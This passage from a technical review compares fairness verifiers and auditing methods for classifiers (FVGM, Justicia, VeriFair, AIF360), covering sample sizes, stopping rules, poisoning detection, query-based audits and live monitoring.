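| Sex, optimised pre-processing | +0.59 | +0.43 | −0.13 | −0.08 | −0.24 | +0.03 |

Both methods improved the ratio and the demographic parity gap, whichever tool was used to measure them. For optimised pre-processing by sex, however, the equalised odds gap fell from 0.30 to 0.06 when measured with Justicia but grew by 0.03 when measured with FVGM. Ghosh and colleagues describe this as a case where the method fails, although the other three metrics measured with FVGM improved, including the causal one.

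The results for reweighing by sex matter more for a verdict. FVGM's ratio rose by 0.96, and because a ratio cannot start below 0, its final value was at least about 0.96, which passes easily. Justicia's final ratio was 0.61, which fails.

The cause cannot be determined from the published figures. The Justicia column is for logistic regression, but the classifier in the FVGM table is not specified, so the two tools may have been run on different classifiers. They also model the population differently, since FVGM learns a Bayesian network, and they may have binned the features differently.

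### Detecting poisoned training data

An attacker can make a classifier less fair by adding misleading examples to its training data. Ghosh and colleagues simulated this attack with 1 to 160 poisoned examples, retraining the classifier and running FVGM on it each time. The disparate impact ratio fell as the number of poisoned examples grew. With a required ratio of 0.9, FVGM would flag the classifier at 160 examples.

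A fixed threshold is therefore rather insensitive to poisoning, and an attacker who knew the threshold could stop just short of it. Comparing each retrained classifier with the previous one would reveal smaller changes. Both measurements need to use the same population model, built from data the attacker could not reach, because otherwise the poisoned examples could alter the model as well as the classifier. Even then, a fall in the ratio shows that the new classifier is less fair but not that it was attacked, because ordinary errors in new training data could have the same effect.

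### Measuring the influence of features

When a classifier fails, the developer will want to know which features are responsible. Ghosh and colleagues define a fairness influence function for this. To find a feature's influence on a group, they replace the feature's distribution with a uniform one, so that a yes-or-no feature gets probability 0.5, and subtract the group's new positive-prediction probability from the original. In the correlated version of the running example, the replacements give:

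| Feature made uniform | p(P) | p(not P) | Gap | Influence with P | Influence without P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.105 | 0.545 | – | – |
| Q | 0.60 | 0.175 | 0.425 | +0.05 | −0.07 |
| R | 0.65 | 0.105 | 0.545 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 0.55 | 0.075 | 0.475 | +0.10 | +0.03 |

Q raises one group's chance of acceptance and lowers the other's, which fits the fact that it is more common among people with P. R has the same weight in the rule as Q, and its influence is zero only because its probability is already 0.5, so an influence near zero is weak evidence that a classifier ignores a feature. S is equally common in both groups but accounts for 0.07 of the gap, because losing a point reduces acceptances more among people with P than among people without P, few of whom the rule accepts anyway.

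Ghosh and colleagues applied the measure to a classifier trained on COMPAS. Its positive-prediction probability was 0.46 for women and 0.61 for men, a ratio of 0.75. A positive prediction means that the classifier predicts the person will reoffend within two years, so the verifier's "most favoured group" is the one most often predicted to reoffend. The probability of the favourable prediction is 0.54 for women and 0.39 for men, a ratio of 0.72. These figures describe only the classifier's predictions. Ghosh and colleagues write that they show men are more likely to reoffend, but showing that would require data on actual reoffending.

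Age had more influence on the result for men than for women. Ghosh and colleagues infer that the classifier gives women of different ages almost the same chance of being predicted to reoffend. They may be right, but age could also have little influence because the women's ages in the data happen to give nearly the same average prediction as a uniform spread of ages. Computing the positive-prediction probability separately for younger and older women would show whether the inference is correct.

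## Sampling-based testing and how it compares

"Sampling" can refer to two ways of testing a classifier. One is to run it on real records and count how many people in each group get a positive decision, as the toolkit AIF360 does. The other is to run it on simulated people drawn from a population model, as VeriFair does. In the Justicia paper, Ghosh and colleagues call only AIF360 "sample-based". They class VeriFair with FairSquare as "distributional" because VeriFair's user has to supply a distribution.

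It is more useful to divide the tools by whether they need a population model. VeriFair and exact verifiers both need one, and if it is wrong, their answers are wrong in the same way. AIF360 doesn't need one, but it can only count the people in the dataset.

### Counting real records

AIF360, short for AI Fairness 360, is an open-source toolkit from 2018. It needs only a dataset with the classifier's predictions and, for equalised odds, the true labels, so it works for any kind of classifier. The main weakness of its results is chance variation. If two groups have nₐ and n_b people and observed acceptance rates pₐ and p_b, the usual 95% margin on the gap between them is

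1.96 · √(pₐ(1 − pₐ)/nₐ + p_b(1 − p_b)/n_b).

With 500 people in each group and rates near one half, the margin of error is about 0.06. A measured gap of 0.10 could come from a true gap anywhere between 0.04 and 0.16, so it doesn't show whether the classifier meets a tolerance of 0.15. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would take about 19,000 people per group.

Having many people in one group does little to make up for having few in the other. With 10,000 people in one group and 100 in the other, the margin is 0.098, and almost all of it comes from the smaller group.

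The disparate impact ratio is uncertain here too when the classifier accepts few people. With 500 people in each group and acceptance rates of 0.050 and 0.045, the ratio's 95% range is about 0.52 to 1.57, so it isn't clear which group the classifier favours.

These margins cover chance alone. They assume that the records are a random sample of the people the classifier will judge.

### Drawing artificial people

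Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama introduced VeriFair in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*. The user supplies a program that returns one random member of the population each time it runs. VeriFair passes that person to the classifier and records the output. Because it uses only the classifier's outputs, it can test the original rule, with its decimal weights and continuous features, without binning or rounding errors.

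The number of draws needed follows from Hoeffding's inequality. After n independent draws from group a, the chance that the observed acceptance rate differs from p(a) by more than η is at most 2e^(−2nη²). To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to take

n = ln(2/δ) / (2η²).

About 119,000 draws per group are enough for an error of at most 0.01 with a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰, since ln(2 · 10¹⁰) is 23.7 and this is divided by 0.0002. The last column of this table is for VeriFair's own inequality, which allows VeriFair to stop at any time.

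| Largest error | Failure probability | Draws, number fixed in advance | Draws, free to stop at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 in 20 | 740 | 2,400 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 20 | 18,400 | 63,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10 billion | 119,000 | 175,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 10 billion | 11.9 million | 17.7 million |

The number of draws needed grows much faster with the required precision than with the required confidence. If the number of draws is fixed in advance, lowering the failure probability from 1 in 20 to 1 in 10 billion takes about six times as many. Reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.001 takes a hundred times as many.

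The number of draws needed per group also rises slowly with the number of groups. To keep the chance of any failure among 40 groups below 10⁻¹⁰, it is enough to keep each group's chance of failure below a fortieth of that. This takes about 137,000 draws per group, or 5.5 million in total.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, a rate near one half, so it requires more draws than necessary when outcomes are rare. In the logistic regression on the Adult census data, one sex had a positive-prediction probability of about 0.005, so an error of 0.01 would make the ratio meaningless. Hoeffding's inequality requires 47 million draws to reduce the error to 0.0005, whereas a normal approximation that uses the actual spread of the answers suggests that roughly a million would be enough.

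For a linear classifier with independent features, the dynamic program takes less computation than sampling. With 30 yes-or-no features and weights of up to 100, the program's table has at most about 22,500 entries. Sampling 119,000 people means generating 3.6 million feature values, and the answer may still be off by 0.01.

Sampling has the advantage when a Bayesian network links many features. FVGM would try about 1.07 billion combinations for 30 linked features. A sampler draws each feature after its parents, so it needs 30 values per person no matter how densely the network is connected.

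Conditioning on a group can waste draws. VeriFair uses rejection sampling, drawing people from the whole population and discarding those who don't meet the condition. In its tests on FairSquare's benchmark, it kept only about a fifth of the people it drew. For a compound group that makes up 1% of the population, it would keep one in a hundred. If the network has no arrows into the sensitive features, the sampler can avoid this waste by setting the group first and then drawing everything else.

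### VeriFair's stopping rule

The user usually can't tell in advance how many draws a verdict will take. The closer a classifier is to the required ratio, the more draws it needs. Checking Hoeffding's inequality after every draw and stopping when the result looks clear is not valid, because each check has its own chance of error and these chances add up.

VeriFair uses an inequality that stays valid however the program decides when to stop. After n draws, the error is at most

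η(n) = √((0.6 · ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + (5/9) · ln(24/δ)) / n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For an error of 0.01 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, this takes about 175,000 draws, nearly half as many again as with a number fixed in advance.

To check whether a minority group's rate is at least 0.8 times a majority group's, VeriFair repeats these steps:

1. Draw another person from each group and update the two estimated rates.
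2. Compute η(n), using half the permitted failure probability for each group.
3. Find the largest ratio these errors allow, (minority rate + η)/(majority rate − η). Its distance from the estimated ratio is the error bound.
4. Return "fair" if the estimated ratio minus the error bound is at least 0.8, and "unfair" if the estimated ratio plus the error bound is below 0.8. Otherwise go back to step 1.

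The next table shows roughly when VeriFair would stop for a required ratio of 0.8 and a total failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰, if the estimated rates matched the true ones. The first row is the insurance rule.

| True probabilities | True ratio | Draws per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.86 and 0.24 | 0.28 | 280 |
| 0.50 and 0.41 | 0.82 | 606,000 |
| 0.50 and 0.405 | 0.81 | 2.4 million |
| 0.50 and 0.4005 | 0.801 | 235 million |
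| 0.50 and 0.40 | 0.80 | no limit |

VeriFair needs about four times as many draws when the true ratio is half as far from the required ratio. When the true ratio is exactly the required 0.8, the range of possible ratios keeps shrinking but almost certainly always includes values both above and below 0.8, so VeriFair keeps drawing. Bastani and colleagues prove that VeriFair stops with probability 1 in all other cases, as long as the majority group's rate isn't zero.

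VeriFair can take days even when the true ratio is only close to the required one. Bastani and colleagues used it to test a neural network that decides whether a sketch shows a dog, comparing the network's success on sketches in the style of people from the United States and from other countries. The ratio was about 0.59. With a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ and a required ratio of 0.85, VeriFair finished in about five minutes. With a required ratio of 0.60 it took 84 hours, and with 0.59 it had not finished after 96 hours.

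The simplest remedy is to decide beforehand how close counts as a tie. With true rates of 0.50 and 0.40, about 2.4 million draws per group reduce the error bound on the ratio to 0.01. The tester can then stop and report a ratio between 0.79 and 0.81.

The dynamic program doesn't have this problem, because its running time doesn't depend on the ratio. If it used exact fractions instead of rounded decimals, it could even confirm a ratio of exactly 0.8.

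### Speed in the published tests

The authors of VeriFair, Justicia and FVGM each published a speed comparison, and in each case their own tool did best overall.

Bastani and colleagues compared VeriFair with FairSquare on FairSquare's benchmark of 39 small problems, with a limit of 900 seconds. VeriFair was faster on 30 of them and finished all 39 within 200 seconds each, while FairSquare timed out on four. The benchmark programs were in Python, and rewriting them in a compiled language made VeriFair much faster. For one decision tree, its time fell from 120 seconds to 0.4, making it clearly faster than FairSquare on a problem where it had been clearly slower. Compiling doesn't speed up FairSquare, because it translates the programs into logical formulas.

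For Justicia, Ghosh and colleagues compared running times on four real datasets, again with a limit of 900 seconds. These are the times in seconds for logistic regression:

| | Ricci | Titanic | COMPAS | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justicia | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| VeriFair | 2.2 | 0.8 | 11.3 | 61.1 |
| FairSquare | timed out | timed out | timed out | timed out |

The largest comparison is the 2022 evaluation of FVGM, for which Ghosh and colleagues built 100 benchmarks from the four datasets above and German Credit. They split each dataset into training and test data in five ways, and for each split they used a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the ordinary features. They ran the tools on logistic regression and linear support vector machines.

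| Verifier | Benchmarks solved within 900 seconds |
|---|---|
| FVGM | 100 |
| VeriFair | more than 90 |
| Justicia | about 80 |
| FairSquare | at most 5 |

FVGM was also 10 to 100 times faster than the others. This is good evidence that its subset-sum method suits linear classifiers better than clauses or boxes do. Ghosh and colleagues attribute Justicia's timeouts to translating linear classifiers into clauses, a step that FVGM avoids.

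The comparison with VeriFair is less conclusive. VeriFair's running time depends on how close each classifier is to the required ratio and on how fast the classifier and population model run, so a different threshold or compiled code could change its score. The main text also doesn't state whether FVGM's times include learning the Bayesian network.

### Accuracy depends on the population model

The artificial problems in FVGM's accuracy test each had one yes-or-no sensitive feature and one to four ordinary features. Within each group, every ordinary feature followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 and its own randomly chosen mean. The true label depended only on the sum of the ordinary features. Ghosh and colleagues trained classifiers on 100 such problems for each number of ordinary features.

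For support vector machines on five features, FVGM's average ratio of 0.094 was close to the true value of 0.089, but Justicia, FairSquare and VeriFair all gave at least 0.233. Ghosh and colleagues attributed the other tools' errors to ignoring correlations among the features.

Sampling noise can't explain VeriFair's error of 0.144. If the true probabilities were 0.90 and 0.08, their ratio would be 0.089, and with 10,000 draws per group the standard error of the estimated ratio would be about 0.003. The error is nearly 50 times that. With more draws, VeriFair's estimate would only have moved closer to the same wrong value.

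VeriFair can account for correlations, because it can sample from any population model that runs as a program. Bastani and colleagues used Bayesian networks in two thirds of their benchmark problems. In the experiment's artificial problems, the features were independent within each group, so a separate set of bell curves for each group would have been a correct model. VeriFair would have converged on the true ratio by sampling from that model, and it would have avoided the binning error that probably accounts for some of FVGM's small discrepancy. The experiment tests each tool together with the population model that Ghosh and colleagues gave it, so it does not show that exact calculation is more accurate than sampling from the same model.

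Justicia's accuracy test has the same limitation. Ghosh and colleagues used the insurance decision tree.

| | True value | Justicia | AIF360 | FairSquare | VeriFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 | – | – |

The 0.99 is close to 1, the ratio that an independent population model gives for this tree. Justicia's faster mode would also have returned 1, so the 0.25 must come from the one-by-one mode.

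AIF360 did as well as Justicia without a model of the population. When a dataset has many people in each group and the question is about people like them, a more complex method is unlikely to do much better than a simple count.

### Why low variation does not show low bias

Ghosh and colleagues argue that Justicia is nevertheless more robust than AIF360. They ran both on samples of different sizes and measured how much the results varied. For the disparate impact ratio, AIF360's standard deviation fell as the samples grew, and Justicia's was 10 to 100 times lower than AIF360's. They explain that AIF360 measures a fixed test set, whereas Justicia estimates the metric for the distribution behind the data.

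But Justicia has to estimate that distribution from the same kind of sample, so the explanation is incomplete. A population model reduces variation by making assumptions, and the accuracy of the result depends on how well those assumptions hold.

The insurance tree shows the extreme case. Under the independent model, its disparate impact ratio is exactly 1 in every sample, whatever the data, so the standard deviation is zero. The true ratio is 0.26, so the error is 0.74 every time. A count that averaged 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.06 would typically be off by about 0.06. The total error combines both parts:

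average squared error = bias² + variance.

Repeating a test on new samples shows the variance of its estimates but not their bias. To find the bias, the tester needs a known correct answer or a method that doesn't rely on the same assumption.

A correct model reduces variation, but usually not by a factor of 10. Suppose a group's scores follow a normal distribution and half its members reach the threshold. Counting acceptances among n people gives a standard error of 0.50/√n, while estimating the average score and applying the normal formula gives about 0.40/√n. This 20% reduction is about what counting would achieve with 57% more records. Reducing the standard error of a count by a factor of 10 takes 100 times as many records.

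Justicia's much larger reduction therefore probably has another cause. Ghosh and colleagues may have used Justicia's faster mode, although the published description of the test doesn't specify the mode. In the faster mode, the ratio hardly varies between samples if the classifier gives the sensitive features little weight, for the same reason that it doesn't vary at all for the insurance tree.

### Audits that rely on queries

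An outside auditor often has neither the weights nor a dataset of past decisions, and can only submit cases and read the answers. Several papers from 2026 examine how much such an auditor can learn.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested which resources help most in estimating a demographic parity gap. They trained 1,650 small classifiers with five input features, then trained neural networks to estimate a classifier's gap from its answers to 4 to 100 queries. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the estimating network was fairly large. Making that network larger reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, while access to the classifier's internal calculations reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

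Goyal and colleagues explain that the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so the outputs contain the information needed to measure it. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), which is about auditing language models, relies on the same property.

The weights of a linear classifier are still useful to an auditor, who can use them to compute the classifier's answers without a query limit. With a population model as well, the auditor can calculate the gap exactly.

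Weights also help an auditor detect manipulated answers, which queries alone can't do. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who sometimes returned the classifier's answer for a different person, chosen to flip the yes-or-no result. From yes-or-no answers alone, their detectors did no better than guessing, however many queries or much computing power they had. Detection improved when the auditor could also see the raw score, and improved further with access to the internal layers. For a linear classifier, an auditor with the genuine weights can recompute any answer that looks suspicious.

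An auditor can sometimes work out a classifier's weights by querying it. Suppose a logistic regression service returns its estimated probability q for each person and accepts any values for the features. Then ln(q/(1 − q)) is the person's score minus the threshold. A query with every feature set to 0 gives the threshold, and a query with only one feature set to 1 then gives that feature's weight, so a classifier with 30 features takes 31 queries. The auditor can then pass the weights to an exact verifier. If the service returns only yes or no, the auditor has to search for the boundary, which takes many more queries.

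Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, consider this kind of reconstruction a drawback because it exposes a confidential model to copying. (Basu also co-wrote Justicia and FVGM.) Their alternative, ALeBi, chooses its queries adaptively and learns how the classifier's treatment differs between groups without recovering the classifier. It estimates the largest difference between any two groups, which is the same demographic parity gap that a verifier computes.

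They prove an upper limit on the number of queries that is proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. Halving the error at most doubles this limit, while a plain count would need four times as many queries. The limit also depends on how complex the possible differences between groups are, so the method saves the most queries when the permitted error must be small and the classifier is of a simple, known type. Ajarra and Basu extend the method to a model owner who falsifies some answers, as long as each part of an answer is false less than half the time.

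Query budgets also matter for language models, where each query costs money. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) aims for accurate estimates from as few queries as possible, but its metric, which compares how well a model ranks cases in each group, has no direct counterpart among the three metrics here.

An audit can also go out of date. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) studies statistical parity when the owner may change the model after the audit. An auditor who can only query the model generally has to collect new answers after each change, while an exact verifier with the new weights can repeat the calculation on the same population model.

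### Monitoring live decisions

A monitor updates its estimate of a deployed system's fairness after each decision the system makes about a real person. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, built monitors that need no model of the system's inner workings. In their tests on simulated bank lending and college admissions, each update took less than a millisecond.

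The width of a monitor's error range depends on how people will use it. A pointwise guarantee covers one moment chosen in advance, such as the end of the year. A uniform guarantee covers every moment at once, so somebody can watch the figure continuously and act as soon as it crosses a limit. For a constant acceptance rate, Cano and colleagues give formulas for both. With a failure probability of 5%, the errors are:

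| Decisions seen in the group | Error at one chosen moment | Error at all moments |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.094 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.031 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.010 |

The error in the estimated gap between two groups can be as large as the sum of the errors in their separate estimates. It also takes longer to collect enough decisions about a small group. If a compound group makes up 1% of applicants, collecting 10,000 decisions about its members requires about a million decisions overall.

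Bastani and colleagues also suggest using VeriFair as a monitor when no population model is available, running it on real people as they arrive. This removes the modelling error, but an unfair classifier may be in use for some time before VeriFair detects the problem.

The figures in the table are not valid if the acceptance rate changes. Cano and colleagues give the example of someone tossing two coins, one with a 90% chance of heads and the other with a 10% chance, who uses each coin for a long time before switching. In the long run half the tosses are heads, but a monitor that assumes a single coin would report a strong bias with high confidence.

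Allowing for such switching takes much more data. In one version described by Cano and colleagues, the monitor needs an upper limit on the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps before the starting point stops affecting the process. The error at one moment is the error from the constant-rate formula multiplied by three times the square root of the mixing time. For a mixing time of 10, this factor is about 9.5, and the monitor needs about 90 times as many decisions for the same accuracy.

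### Choosing a method and checking the result

The choice depends mainly on what the tester can get hold of.

| What the tester has | Method | What the answer covers |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, and a population model with few links between features | exact verifier | the modelled population, with no sampling error |
| Weights or unlimited queries, and a population model with many links | drawing artificial people | the modelled population, with a small chosen chance of error |
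| Predictions for many real people in every group | counting, for example with AIF360 | the population the records come from, within a margin |
| A limited number of queries | active auditing | the population the queries represent, if the answers are genuine |
| A stream of live decisions | monitoring | the people the system has judged, or future ones if rates stay the same |

Vidal and Ferry distinguish auditing, which looks for a violation, from verification, which aims to prove there is none. An audit that finds no violation is weak evidence of fairness if it tested few people. Counting or drawing enough people to get a narrow margin of error comes closer to verification, but always leaves some chance that the result is wrong.

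When every group has thousands of real records, counting should come first. An exact verifier adds most when the tester wants to know what would happen if the population changed, when there are too many compound groups to search by hand, or when the classifier is so close to a limit that sampling would take too long. Neither approach is reliable for a group with 20 records, because a count has a margin of error of about 0.2 and the verifier's precise figure depends on what the population model assumes about that group.

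Where the tester has both weights and records, it is worth running three calculations and comparing them group by group:

1. Compute each group's positive-prediction probability with the exact verifier, which uses the encoded classifier.
2. Draw about 100,000 people per group from the same population model and run the original classifier on them. A clear difference from step 1 comes from binning or rounding, or from a mistake in the software.
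3. Run the original classifier on real records that played no part in fitting the population model, and count the acceptances. A difference from step 2 that is too large to be chance means that the population model doesn't match the people in the records.

Two of the earlier examples show how this works, using published acceptance rates for people aged 40 or over in place of large counts of real records.

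| | Exact verifier | Artificial people, original classifier | Real records | Cause of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance rule with ten bins | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.24 | binning |
| Insurance tree, independent model | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.18 | population model |

For the insurance rule, 100,000 draws give a 95% margin of error of about 0.003, so the difference of 0.04 can't be chance. For the tree, the exact verifier and the test on artificial people agree perfectly, but both are wrong. Their agreement confirms the arithmetic, but only the real records can test the population model.

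With 500 real records for the older group, the count in step 3 has a margin of about 0.04, so a smaller error in the population model could go unnoticed. Checking many groups can also produce false alarms. Among 40 compound groups, about two will fall outside their 95% margins by chance even if the population model is right. A group that misses by several times its margin, or a set of related groups that all miss in the same direction, is a better reason to revise the model.
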